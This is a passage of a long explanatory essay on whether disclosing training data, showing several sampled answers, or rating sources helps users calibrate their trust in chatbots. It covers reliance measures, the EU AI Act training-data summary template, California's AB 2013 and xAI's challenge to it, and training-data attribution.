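# Disclosing training data, showing several answers and rating sources: transparency measures for language models and their effect on user trust

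## The three proposals and what calibrated trust means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many people now ask questions they would once have typed into a search engine. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the reader can check who published each one and decide which to believe. Bailey and Schneider (2023), in *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True*, complained that a chatbot instead returns a few paragraphs without explaining where the information came from. Chatbots have since begun to show links, though not for every answer, and wrong answers still tend to read as smoothly as right ones.

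Critics have proposed three remedies. Providers could disclose a model's training data. Systems could show several answers to a question instead of one. The system or an outside party could assess how credible an answer's sources are. Each remedy is meant to help people believe right answers and doubt wrong ones. This effect is hard to test, because a disclosure can easily make people more suspicious without making them any better at telling good answers from bad.

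### How a model produces an answer

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous body of text, called the training data or corpus. The model predicts a missing word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the real word slightly more probable next time. *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, an opinion article in Scientific American, gives the example of sentences that begin "It's cloudy today, it might". After training on enough of them, the model assigns a high probability to "rain". In a later stage, people score the model's outputs for qualities such as accuracy and relevance, and the developer uses the scores to adjust it further. The finished model has many billions of parameters, which are not organized by source. One page of a physics textbook may have changed a great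 many of them, and thousands of other pages changed the same ones.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it samples each answer word by word. It computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), and the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Chatbots usually pick at random in proportion to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely word. If "rain" has a probability of 70% and "snow" 15%, the system will sometimes choose "snow". A setting controls the amount of randomness, and an explainer from Kennesaw State University (2023) recommends less for factual questions and more for poems. Each chosen word also affects later predictions, so one different word near the beginning can lead to a different conclusion.

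Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, software searches the web or a private collection for passages that look relevant and adds them to the user's question. The model then predicts words from both. This lets a system use documents newer than its training data, and because the software knows where it found each document, it can show a citation. However, the model still uses its parameters to generate the text, and nothing in the mechanism forces every sentence to come from the passages. Retrieval also does not always produce visible sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. Although browsing was switched on, sources appeared in only 17 of 48 tasks in the first round, and people generally had to ask for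 them.

An answer can therefore come from the training data that shaped the model's parameters or from documents that the system retrieved for that particular question. A citation normally identifies a retrieved document and reveals nothing about the training data. An answer about a drug dose might link to a hospital's website even though the number came from the parameters. Santa Clara University's *Certainly Here Is a Blog Post* describes a button in Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, that checked a finished response and coloured some sentences green, with links to web pages. Such a link shows that a web page resembles the sentence, but not how the model arrived at it.

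### What the three proposals ask for

Disclosure of training data is the oldest of the demands. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023), which catalogued errors from the chatbot's first months, already objected that undisclosed data sources left users unable to cite its answers properly or verify them. The opinion article in Scientific American goes furthest, arguing that developers should publish the text on which every consumer chatbot was first trained, much as a food label lists ingredients. Most disclosures are more modest, and might name the largest licensed sources and say whether the developer trained on its own users' data (*What Carries Forward?*, 2026). These are all corpus-level disclosures, which describe the whole body of training data and are the same for every answer. A more ambitious version is training-data attribution, the identification of particular training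 documents that influenced or match one output. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) supports attribution, arguing that a model deserves full trust only if it can point users to the training text that backs up its output. It also concedes that people might trust such pointers without ever opening them.

The case for showing several answers starts from the fact that language models sample their responses, so the same question can produce different answers. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) argues that a user who sees one definitive-looking response may assume that the system is highly certain and has a single correct answer to each query. Someone who asks for the year of a treaty and sees only "1887" may take it as fact, but would probably suspect a guess if they saw "1887", "1889" and "1901" side by side. *Surfacing Variations to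 Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) applies the same reasoning to blind and low-vision people, who often cannot compare a description with the picture and so find it even harder to tell when a single polished description is wrong.

Rating sources addresses a different weakness. Models learn most from what is most common in their data, and common statements are not always the best-informed ones. An article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of fractals, where popular definitions are so numerous that ChatGPT's answer favors them over the rigorous one. The remedy would be to assess each source's credibility, meaning how far it deserves belief on the matter in question. Credibility is separate from support. A source supports a claim if it states or implies it, so a crank's website may support an answer word for word without being credible.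 Credibility also depends on the claim, since a newspaper can be reliable on elections and poor on nutrition. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites recent benchmark work that treats this variation as a core limitation of giving each source one overall rating.

Users themselves ask for some of these measures. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about false but plausible answers from ChatGPT. One in five suggested that models should cite sources consistently. Several wanted a score showing how confident the system was, 16% wanted clear warnings, and a few wanted to see the underlying data. Nobody seems to have asked for several answers, although a confidence score would serve a similar purpose. Specialists made related requests in focus groups that Halstead,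 Green and colleagues (2025) held with 27 users of research data for *From keywords to semantics*. They wanted a page of search results so that they could choose a dataset themselves, and they judged candidates partly by document type and number of citations.

These requests are evidence that people want the features, but weaker evidence that the features would work, since people may ask for citations and then not open them. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verify a model's output and 11% said they never do. But some of those who said they always verify also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically, and the paper cites an industry survey in which only 27% of people in Germany verified AI-generated content.

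### Trust, reliance and their measures

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, made the distinction between trust as a belief and reliance as a behaviour central to the field. It defines trust broadly, as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For a question-answering system, trust is more narrowly the user's belief that its answers are correct, which researchers usually measure with a rating. Reliance is what the user then does, usually measured by whether the final decision matches the system's answer. A person's reliance may not match their trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a student with a deadline may rely on a chatbot that they do not much believe.

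Overreliance means following answers that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting answers that are right. Lee and See give examples of both from before chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

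Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the actual chance that the answer is correct. This definition combines two properties that Lee and See distinguish. They use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between the level of trust and the system's capability, and "resolution" for how finely trust separates higher capability from lower. Someone who gives every answer from an 80%-accurate model an 80% chance of being right has the correct level of trust but no resolution, so they have no reason to treat any answer differently from the next. Because a chatbot's errors are scattered among good answers, a disclosure could help mainly by improving resolution.

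The survey by Ryser and colleagues shows how easily other changes in trust can be mistaken for calibration. One participant, on seeing an example of a false answer, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This is a general loss of trust that extends to correct answers. Another participant reported trusting the information fully when an error would be harmless and only 70 to 80% when it had to be correct. The paper counts adjusting trust to the stakes in this way as calibration. High stakes are a good reason to check an answer, but they do not change the chance that it is right.

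Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that subjective impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. In 20 of the 22, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. Researchers can use the first and final answers to calculate the four figures below, following the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

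| Measure | Cases counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | The final answer matches the model's | All cases |
| Switch fraction | The user changes to the model's answer | Cases in which the user's first answer differed from the model's |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | The user gives up a wrong answer for the model's right one | Cases in which the user began wrong and the model was right |
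| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | The user keeps a right answer against the model's wrong one | Cases in which the user began right and the model was wrong |

Measures of agreement and switching don't account for who was right, but RAIR and RSR do. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits both to Schemmer and colleagues, who defined them in 2023. A person who always defers to the model scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while someone who never follows its advice scores the reverse. To score high on both, a person has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

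*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) shows that similar agreement fractions can hide opposite errors. Some participants in its experiment saw advice from a single AI that was right in exactly 70% of cases. Those guessing whether a person earned more than $50,000 ended up agreeing with it 86% of the time, and those predicting whether a defendant would reoffend agreed 80% of the time. The income group took correct advice in 59% of the cases where they needed it, but held on to their own correct answers only 49% of the time when the AI contradicted them. For the reoffending group, the figures were 36% and 73%. The income group deferred to the AI too readily, while the reoffending group was too reluctant to do so. The agreement fraction obscures this difference because it also counts the cases in which person and AI agreed from the start.

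RAIR and RSR leave out cases in which the user and the model begin with the same wrong answer. They also require users to form an answer before seeing the model's, which people who consult a chatbot seldom do. Many chatbot studies therefore record only whether users agree with the model, separating cases where it was right from cases where it was wrong. In the first round of the study by Kim and colleagues, participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first response in 33 of the 34 tasks where it was correct and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that overreliance is a bigger problem than underreliance.

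### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. For each question, a user either follows the model's answer or sets it aside and works alone. A user working alone is right 30% of the time, whatever the model's answer was. On average, the number of correct final answers is then the number of correct model answers the user follows, plus 0.3 for each answer the user sets aside.

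| How the user behaves | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Answers set aside | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 90% of all answers | 72 | 18 | 10 | 75 |
| Follows 60% of all answers | 48 | 12 | 40 | 60 |
| Follows 90% of right and 50% of wrong answers | 72 | 10 | 18 | about 77 |
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows only right answers | 80 | 0 | 20 | 86 |

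The user who follows 60% of all answers accepts 12 wrong ones, while the user who follows 90% accepts 18. An experiment that measured only overreliance would make the lower trust look like a success. But the 60% user also rejects 24 more right answers and ends up 15 worse overall, so lower trust is not the same as better calibration. Confusing the two is a practical danger, because in the review by Raees and Papangelis 13 of the 22 experiments reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance.

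The user who follows 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones does better, scoring about 77, because they can partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they would have scored 80 by believing everything. When the model is much more accurate than the person, blind agreement produces high final accuracy, so an experimenter who looks at accuracy alone can mistake deference for judgement. Rejecting a right answer loses 0.7 of a correct answer on average, while rejecting a wrong one gains 0.3. To break even, a warning therefore has to make people reject seven wrong answers for every three right ones. Suspicion spread evenly over this model's output would make them reject four right answers for every wrong one.

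### When a disclosure calibrates trust

A disclosure calibrates trust only if it is true and diagnostic, and if users notice it, understand it and act on it in the right direction. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar list in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, drawing on research into how people judge one another's personalities. In their model, a cue must be relevant and available, and the person must detect and use it. The model explains how people arrive at a judgement, but to calibrate trust, a disclosure must also be accurate and the judgement must lead to sensible behaviour. Schlicker and colleagues note that stakes, time pressure and conformity can all keep people from acting in line with their trust.

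It is hard to guarantee that what a model discloses about its sources is true. Information Matters' *Trust but Verify* (2023) reports that the pages cited by an AI search service often don't contain the cited text or anything close to it, yet the citations make the answer look authoritative. A model's own account of its sources can also be wrong. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a method of training models to state which pieces of supplied information they relied on. Trained models do this more accurately than untrained ones, but they still sometimes list information they didn't use or omit information they did. A user may therefore take "RELIED ON: none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge when it did not.

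A disclosed fact is diagnostic when it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose that, for the same 100 questions, a mark appears on 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of the 52 answers with the mark, 48 (92%) are right. Of the 48 without it, 32 (67%) are right. If the mark appeared on 60% of right and wrong answers alike, both groups would be 80% right, and the mark would not help users tell which answers were more likely to be right. A corpus-level disclosure is the same for every answer. It might help someone choose between two models, or warn them that a model's training data contains little about their subject, but it cannot by itself separate the model's good answers on that subject from its bad ones. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes testing any such cue by varying the quality it is supposed to reflect and checking whether people's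 trust changes with it.

People must also see the disclosure and read it correctly. Some interfaces highlight words that the model chose with low probability. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that users can interpret the highlighting only if they know that it reflects uncertainty about the token, which may be only a choice between two synonyms, and not uncertainty about the meaning of the sentence. Most people with a question will never open a document listing a provider's data sources, even one that the law requires.

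Understanding a signal does not determine how people use it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty information at several levels of detail. Marking individual tokens raised overall agreement with the AI, but the results suggest it did not make people better at spotting errors. Marking the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's stated uncertainty and saw less need to check. Experiments on citations and multiple answers also need to test whether people treat a feature meant to prompt scrutiny as a substitute for it.

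The right direction also depends on what users can do when they doubt an answer. In the example with the mark, the 48 unmarked answers are still right two times in three, while the user working alone is right three times in ten. A user who trusts only the marked answers and works out the rest alone gets about 62 correct, compared with 80 for a user who believes every answer. A user who instead looks up the unmarked ones, and gets 90% of them right, ends up with about 91 correct.

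## What providers disclose about their training data

A corpus-level disclosure can take four forms, which differ in how much an outsider can check. The fullest is the training text itself, which anyone could search for a name, a sentence or an error. A dataset list names the collections the developer used, such as Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. If a collection is public and the list gives its version, an outsider can download and inspect it. A domain list names websites but not the pages taken from them. A prose summary describes the material in general terms, such as "scientific and technical content", and gives the reader nothing to look up.

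The opinion article in Scientific American calls for developers to publish the training text itself, because that text shapes how a chatbot behaves. A model trained on Reddit posts will write like a Reddit user. People who worry about toxic content could avoid chatbots trained on unpleasant sites, and public pressure might stop companies from using conspiracy sites. The article also calls for developers to publish the guidelines they give to the people who score a model's answers. These disclosures would help someone choose between chatbots, but someone checking whether a chatbot gave the right year for a treaty would have to search the training text for that treaty, and could just as well search the web.

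OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for its model GPT-5.5. Reading 10 trillion tokens without a break would take one person about 57,000 years, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Search tools could make a published corpus usable, but publishing it would mean republishing the copyrighted books and articles in it. Laws in the European Union and California require only summaries of training data.

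### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission adopted on 24 July 2025. The duty began on 2 August 2025 and also covers free and open-source models. A provider must publish the summary on its website, and wherever it distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. Providers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reasonably recover the information.

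The Commission designed the form mainly for people with legal rights to enforce. Its notice first lists copyright holders, who need to know whether a provider used their work, and then people whose personal data a provider may have collected. It also mentions companies that build products on a model, academic researchers and competitors. Only one sentence covers consumers, stating that their interests "may also be relevant". The stated aims do not include helping readers judge an answer, which explains much of the form's content.

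| Part of the form | What the provider must give | What the provider may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | A band for each medium. For text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| General characteristics | Types of content, latest date of collection, languages | Regional or demographic detail that is not readily available |
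| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the provider has such licences, and for which media | Who granted them, and for what |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are already publicly known, and a general description of the others | Names that are not publicly known |
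| Pages the provider crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains | All other domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from | The amount |
| Synthetic data | Names of the marketed models that generated it, and information about any others | The amount |
| Other sources | A prose description, for example of scanned documents or data written by hired workers | Names and amounts |
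| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content | Internal business practices |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the provider used in that medium. At most 33 text datasets can pass this threshold. A provider that used 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets larger than 150 billion tokens. It could leave a 100-billion-token dataset of medical papers unnamed, though that dataset might matter more to someone with a medical question than any on the list.

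For web pages, the provider ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top tenth. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers need to give only the main part of each address, so a platform that hosts thousands of blogs could appear as a single line. The rule also covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that took most of its web text from there could comply by naming Common Crawl, without listing any of the sites in it. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a particular site that is not on the list.

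To protect trade secrets, the Commission requires much less detail in some rows of the table than in others. It requires the least about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know their work is being used. This makes sense for enforcing copyright but doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a chatbot's medical answers draw on licensed textbooks or forum posts.

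The form covers every stage of training, but it does not require providers to describe retrieved documents unless the model later learns from them. The Commission concedes in a footnote that the influence of such documents on an output "may be significant", and lets providers describe them voluntarily. The mandatory summary therefore leaves out the documents that a chatbot is most likely to cite.

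### What the companies published

Large companies were slow to comply. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that there were no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or the newest models from the French company Mistral. OpenAI and Google had instead put very brief descriptions of their training data in their model cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. In March 2026, open-source developers were ahead in complying, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

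Most of the major providers published a summary around 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, listed the summaries its researchers had found. AIAL's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI. It now also includes the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, whereas in August the group had found only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The tally also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the group could find none, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The group calls that list preliminary,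 and some of the models may not need their own summary, because one summary can cover several models with the same training data.

AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed for this purpose in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
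|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft, MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Small open developers received the top grades, while the chatbots that most people use scored in the lower half of the scale. The grades come from one research group that wants fuller disclosure, and they do not bind the AI Office. They measure how well a summary meets the aims of the AI Act, so a summary could earn an A+ without helping someone decide whether an answer is right.

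OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) illustrates these problems. The model went on the EU market on 23 April 2026, but the first version of the summary is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and does not give the version. Common Crawl publishes new versions regularly, so an outsider cannot tell which pages the model learned from. The form calls for the top 10% of crawled domains, but OpenAI instead lists kinds of site: "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals. OpenAI answered the yes-or-no question about whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders by adding a third box, marked "Other", and ticking it.

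Other answers are more informative. OpenAI states that it crawled the web from about 2018 to December 2025 and that its crawler is called GPTBot. It also says that it generated synthetic data with models including GPT-5.4, paid experienced professionals to write examples of their work, and may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings. A website owner could use this information to block GPTBot, and a ChatGPT user could decide to opt out.

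AIAL found in its August assessment that no provider, including OpenAI, had named the websites it crawled. Mistral had not named its crawler either. Many statements were too vague to commit the company to much. For example, Anthropic said that "some data" dated from before a certain point, and Microsoft said that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content. Google covered whole families of models with one document, although the models in a family can differ in their training. The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

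The AI Office can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later that EU officials had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had also contacted developers that had not published the training-data form, but it did not name them. A company that ignores a formal request receives a second one, and can then be fined for not replying. These steps have not yet settled whether providers may list categories of sites instead of domains, and the value of the European summaries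 depends heavily on the answer.

### California's law and the challenge to it

California passed its own law, Assembly Bill 2013, in 2024. *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post documentation about their training data before making a generative AI system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and also covers systems released since the start of 2022.

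*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that the state's law requires developers to cover. Developers have to identify where each dataset came from or who owns it, describe its purpose and contents, and estimate how many data points it contains. They must state whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate information about consumers. They must also report any cleaning or processing, the dates of collection and first use, and any use of synthetic data. Some security, aviation and military systems are exempt, but small companies and open models are not. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition statute.

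California's list is in some ways broader than the EU's. For example, it requires developers to state whether their data includes copyrighted work. But it has no equivalent of the 3% threshold or the top tenth of domains, and the term "high-level summary" lets companies decide how much detail to give. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both given broad descriptions without detailing particular datasets. OpenAI's description covers all its systems together and divides the data into public material, material from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. This would describe almost any large chatbot, so it gives little help to someone choosing between them.

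Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law at the end of 2025. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property by forcing it to disclose trade secrets. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like many other disclosures companies must make, so the requirement should face a less strict test.

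On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to advance a substantial government interest directly and to go no further than necessary, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. One of its judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The ruling will decide only whether to suspend the law for now, and the constitutional claims will go back to the lower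 court.

### Trade secrets and copyright

xAI's complaint describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", in words that Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes. The company later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is a reasonable worry. Developers compete partly by finding good data, and a competitor who learned that a certain archive had proved worth crawling could crawl it too.

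CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted work that it obtained from other people. That is a fair complaint about who benefits, but a company's selection of public material can still be a trade secret. California gives a better answer, which is that the law calls for high-level descriptions and xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarizes a brief supporting the state, also argues that the law does not appear to burden the company's speech unduly.

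The strength of the trade-secret objection depends on the form of disclosure. It is weak against a statement that a model learned from "publicly available data", which every competitor already assumes. It is stronger against a ranked list of domains, because choosing them is part of the developer's own work. The Commission tried to avoid the problem by letting providers withhold the proportions in which they mix sources, and by limiting the required list to the largest tenth of domains. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative show that a developer can disclose far more than OpenAI does and still release models. However, both build openly as a matter of principle, so their example does not show how much disclosure would harm a company that competes on secret data.

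Copyright holders, by contrast, complain that the summaries reveal too little. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings might learn from California's disclosures which source to check and for which years, as Popular AI points out, but she would not find a list of works. The Commission responds that the AI Act requires a summary, which should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed", and that a work-by-work list would go beyond the law.

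Companies also have a legal reason to be vague in the summaries they fill in, since a detailed list could become evidence against them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train Claude. AIAL found that Anthropic's summary did not list the domains the company had scraped, and that no provider's summary mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Legal risk may not be the reason for these omissions.

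A disclosure has to be true to help anyone decide how much to trust a model, and outsiders can seldom check what a provider says about its training data. The AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the disclosure form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used particular works. Even a court with the power to compel answers can struggle to find out. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

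### What a corpus description can say about an answer

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that even full and accurate disclosure by a provider would not tell a reader what to believe. Magnus, a philosopher, considers whether transparency could justify accepting a chatbot's output without confirmation from another source. Magnus objects that companies keep many details secret, and that a reader who knew them all "still could not form a sensible expectation" of how likely the output is to be true.

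Magnus's reason is that a chatbot has a model of how people write but no separate model of the things they write about. A language model trained on records of chess games, together with commentary, anecdotes and fans' chatter, might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or respond to its opponent's move with a story about Bobby Fischer. Its training data included all the right information about chess, but also a great deal else, and the model distinguishes the two only by numerical weights, which something earlier in the conversation can override.

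Magnus gives a real example of this. The James–Rudner–Douglas thesis is an idea in the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers mention by name. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about it directly in 2023, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When Magnus asked first about a well-known related argument, and then how the thesis was connected to it, the chatbot produced several paragraphs that were often terrible. In one exchange it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the name alone shows that Popper and Lewis are wrong. The training data was the same for the made-up answers as for the first reply, so even a perfect description of it could not have shown a reader which reply to believe.

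Part of this argument is open to dispute. Magnus discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training data is much more mixed, so any such representation sits inside a larger model of everything people write. Someone who thinks chatbots do represent the world can reject this reply and still accept the conclusion about disclosure, because a corpus description is the same for every answer.

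A tax adviser could put 500 tax questions to a chatbot, check the answers, and have a fair idea of how it will do on the next one, so the claim that nobody could form a sensible expectation is too strong. Magnus objects that any such figure depends on the chatbot, the version, the topic and the phrasing. That is a good reason to repeat the test when the model changes, but it does not make the result worthless. However, the adviser can run the test without knowing anything about the training data. If such testing is the way to learn how reliable a chatbot is on tax, disclosure still lacks a justification.

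The best argument for disclosure is that it can warn readers of gaps, as Magnus's own example shows. A reader who knew that hardly anyone had written about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis would have had good reason to doubt several fluent paragraphs on it. If a model's training data ends in February 2026 and the system does not retrieve anything newer, its answer about an election in May can only be a guess. A model trained on little Maltese text, or few documents on maritime law, is likely to be less reliable in those areas than on American history. Although the description of the training data is the same for every answer, comparing it with the question can give readers a reason to trust some answers less than others.

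Knowing about a gap in a model's training data helps users only if they can answer the affected questions more accurately than the model. Suppose the model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly gets 8 of 20 right in an area its training data barely covers, and 72 of the other 80. A user who believes every answer gets 80 right. A user who knows about the gap can rely on the model for the 80 well-covered questions and look up the other 20. If looking things up works 90% of the time, this user gets 72 plus 18, or 90 right. A user who knows about the gap but has nowhere to look, and is right only 30% of the time alone, gets 72 plus 6, or 78. This is slightly worse than believing every answer, because the model is right 40% of the time even in its weak area.

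The warning would also miss many errors. Eight of the 80 well-covered questions still have wrong answers, and users cannot identify them from the description. A well-covered subject is not necessarily safe either, as the popular definitions of fractals show. Good coverage is a much weaker reason to trust an answer than a gap in the data is to doubt one.

A disclosure can give even this limited help only if it is specific enough for someone to find the gap. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 describes the languages as "multilingual, with strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. A Maltese speaker cannot tell whether the model saw a great deal of Maltese or very little, and the EU form does not require the company to give proportions. The summary describes the training datasets as covering various periods, "with some data collected no later than February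 2026". February is the likely end of the data, but the wording does not confirm this, and the summary does not show how thin the coverage becomes in the final months. The domain list would be the best guide to the subjects covered, but OpenAI did not provide one.

In the California case, Judge Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could usefully evaluate xAI's models from information about their datasets, in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He was surely right. A parent could prefer a chatbot that did not learn from a certain forum, and an artist could boycott one that learned from pirated books. But the legal question was whether anyone could learn anything useful about the models, which is a far lower standard than calibrated trust.

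Most people will never compare a chatbot's training data with their question, so if these disclosures improve anyone's judgement, they will probably do so through specialists. In its notice, the Commission says it expects companies that build products on a model to use the summary to assess how diverse the data is, and researchers to use it to study the model's limitations. A company making a legal assistant for Polish courts might notice that the listed domains include hardly any Polish legal sites. It could then test how often the model gets Polish law wrong and show a warning whenever a user asks about the subject. A lawyer would find that warning far more useful than a seven-page form on a help page, although it would appear above every answer about Polish law, including the correct ones.

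## Tracing one answer back to the training data

Training-data attribution gives a different result for each answer, so it could help a reader tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones on the same subject. If a model dates a treaty to 1887 and a search of its training data finds a history of the treaty with that date, the reader has some reason to believe the answer. If the model says 1901 and the search finds only a railway timetable, the reader has a reason to check. A few experiments bear on whether good documents turn up more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

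The opinion paper *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* argues that models should cite their training text for whatever they present as objective fact, unless the content plainly comes from the user's own text, as in a translation. A story about telekinetic penguins, for example, would need a citation only where it describes how real penguins survive the cold. The paper recommends that developers record where each training text came from, so that a model can learn to write the citation along with the claim.

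The risk that people will trust citations without opening them is more serious because no automated system will always cite correctly, as the paper also acknowledges. A wrong citation that nobody opens raises trust in a wrong answer. The paper expresses the hope that developers will clean their data until every citation is trustworthy by default, but this would be very hard to do for trillions of words.

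### Backing an answer and causing it

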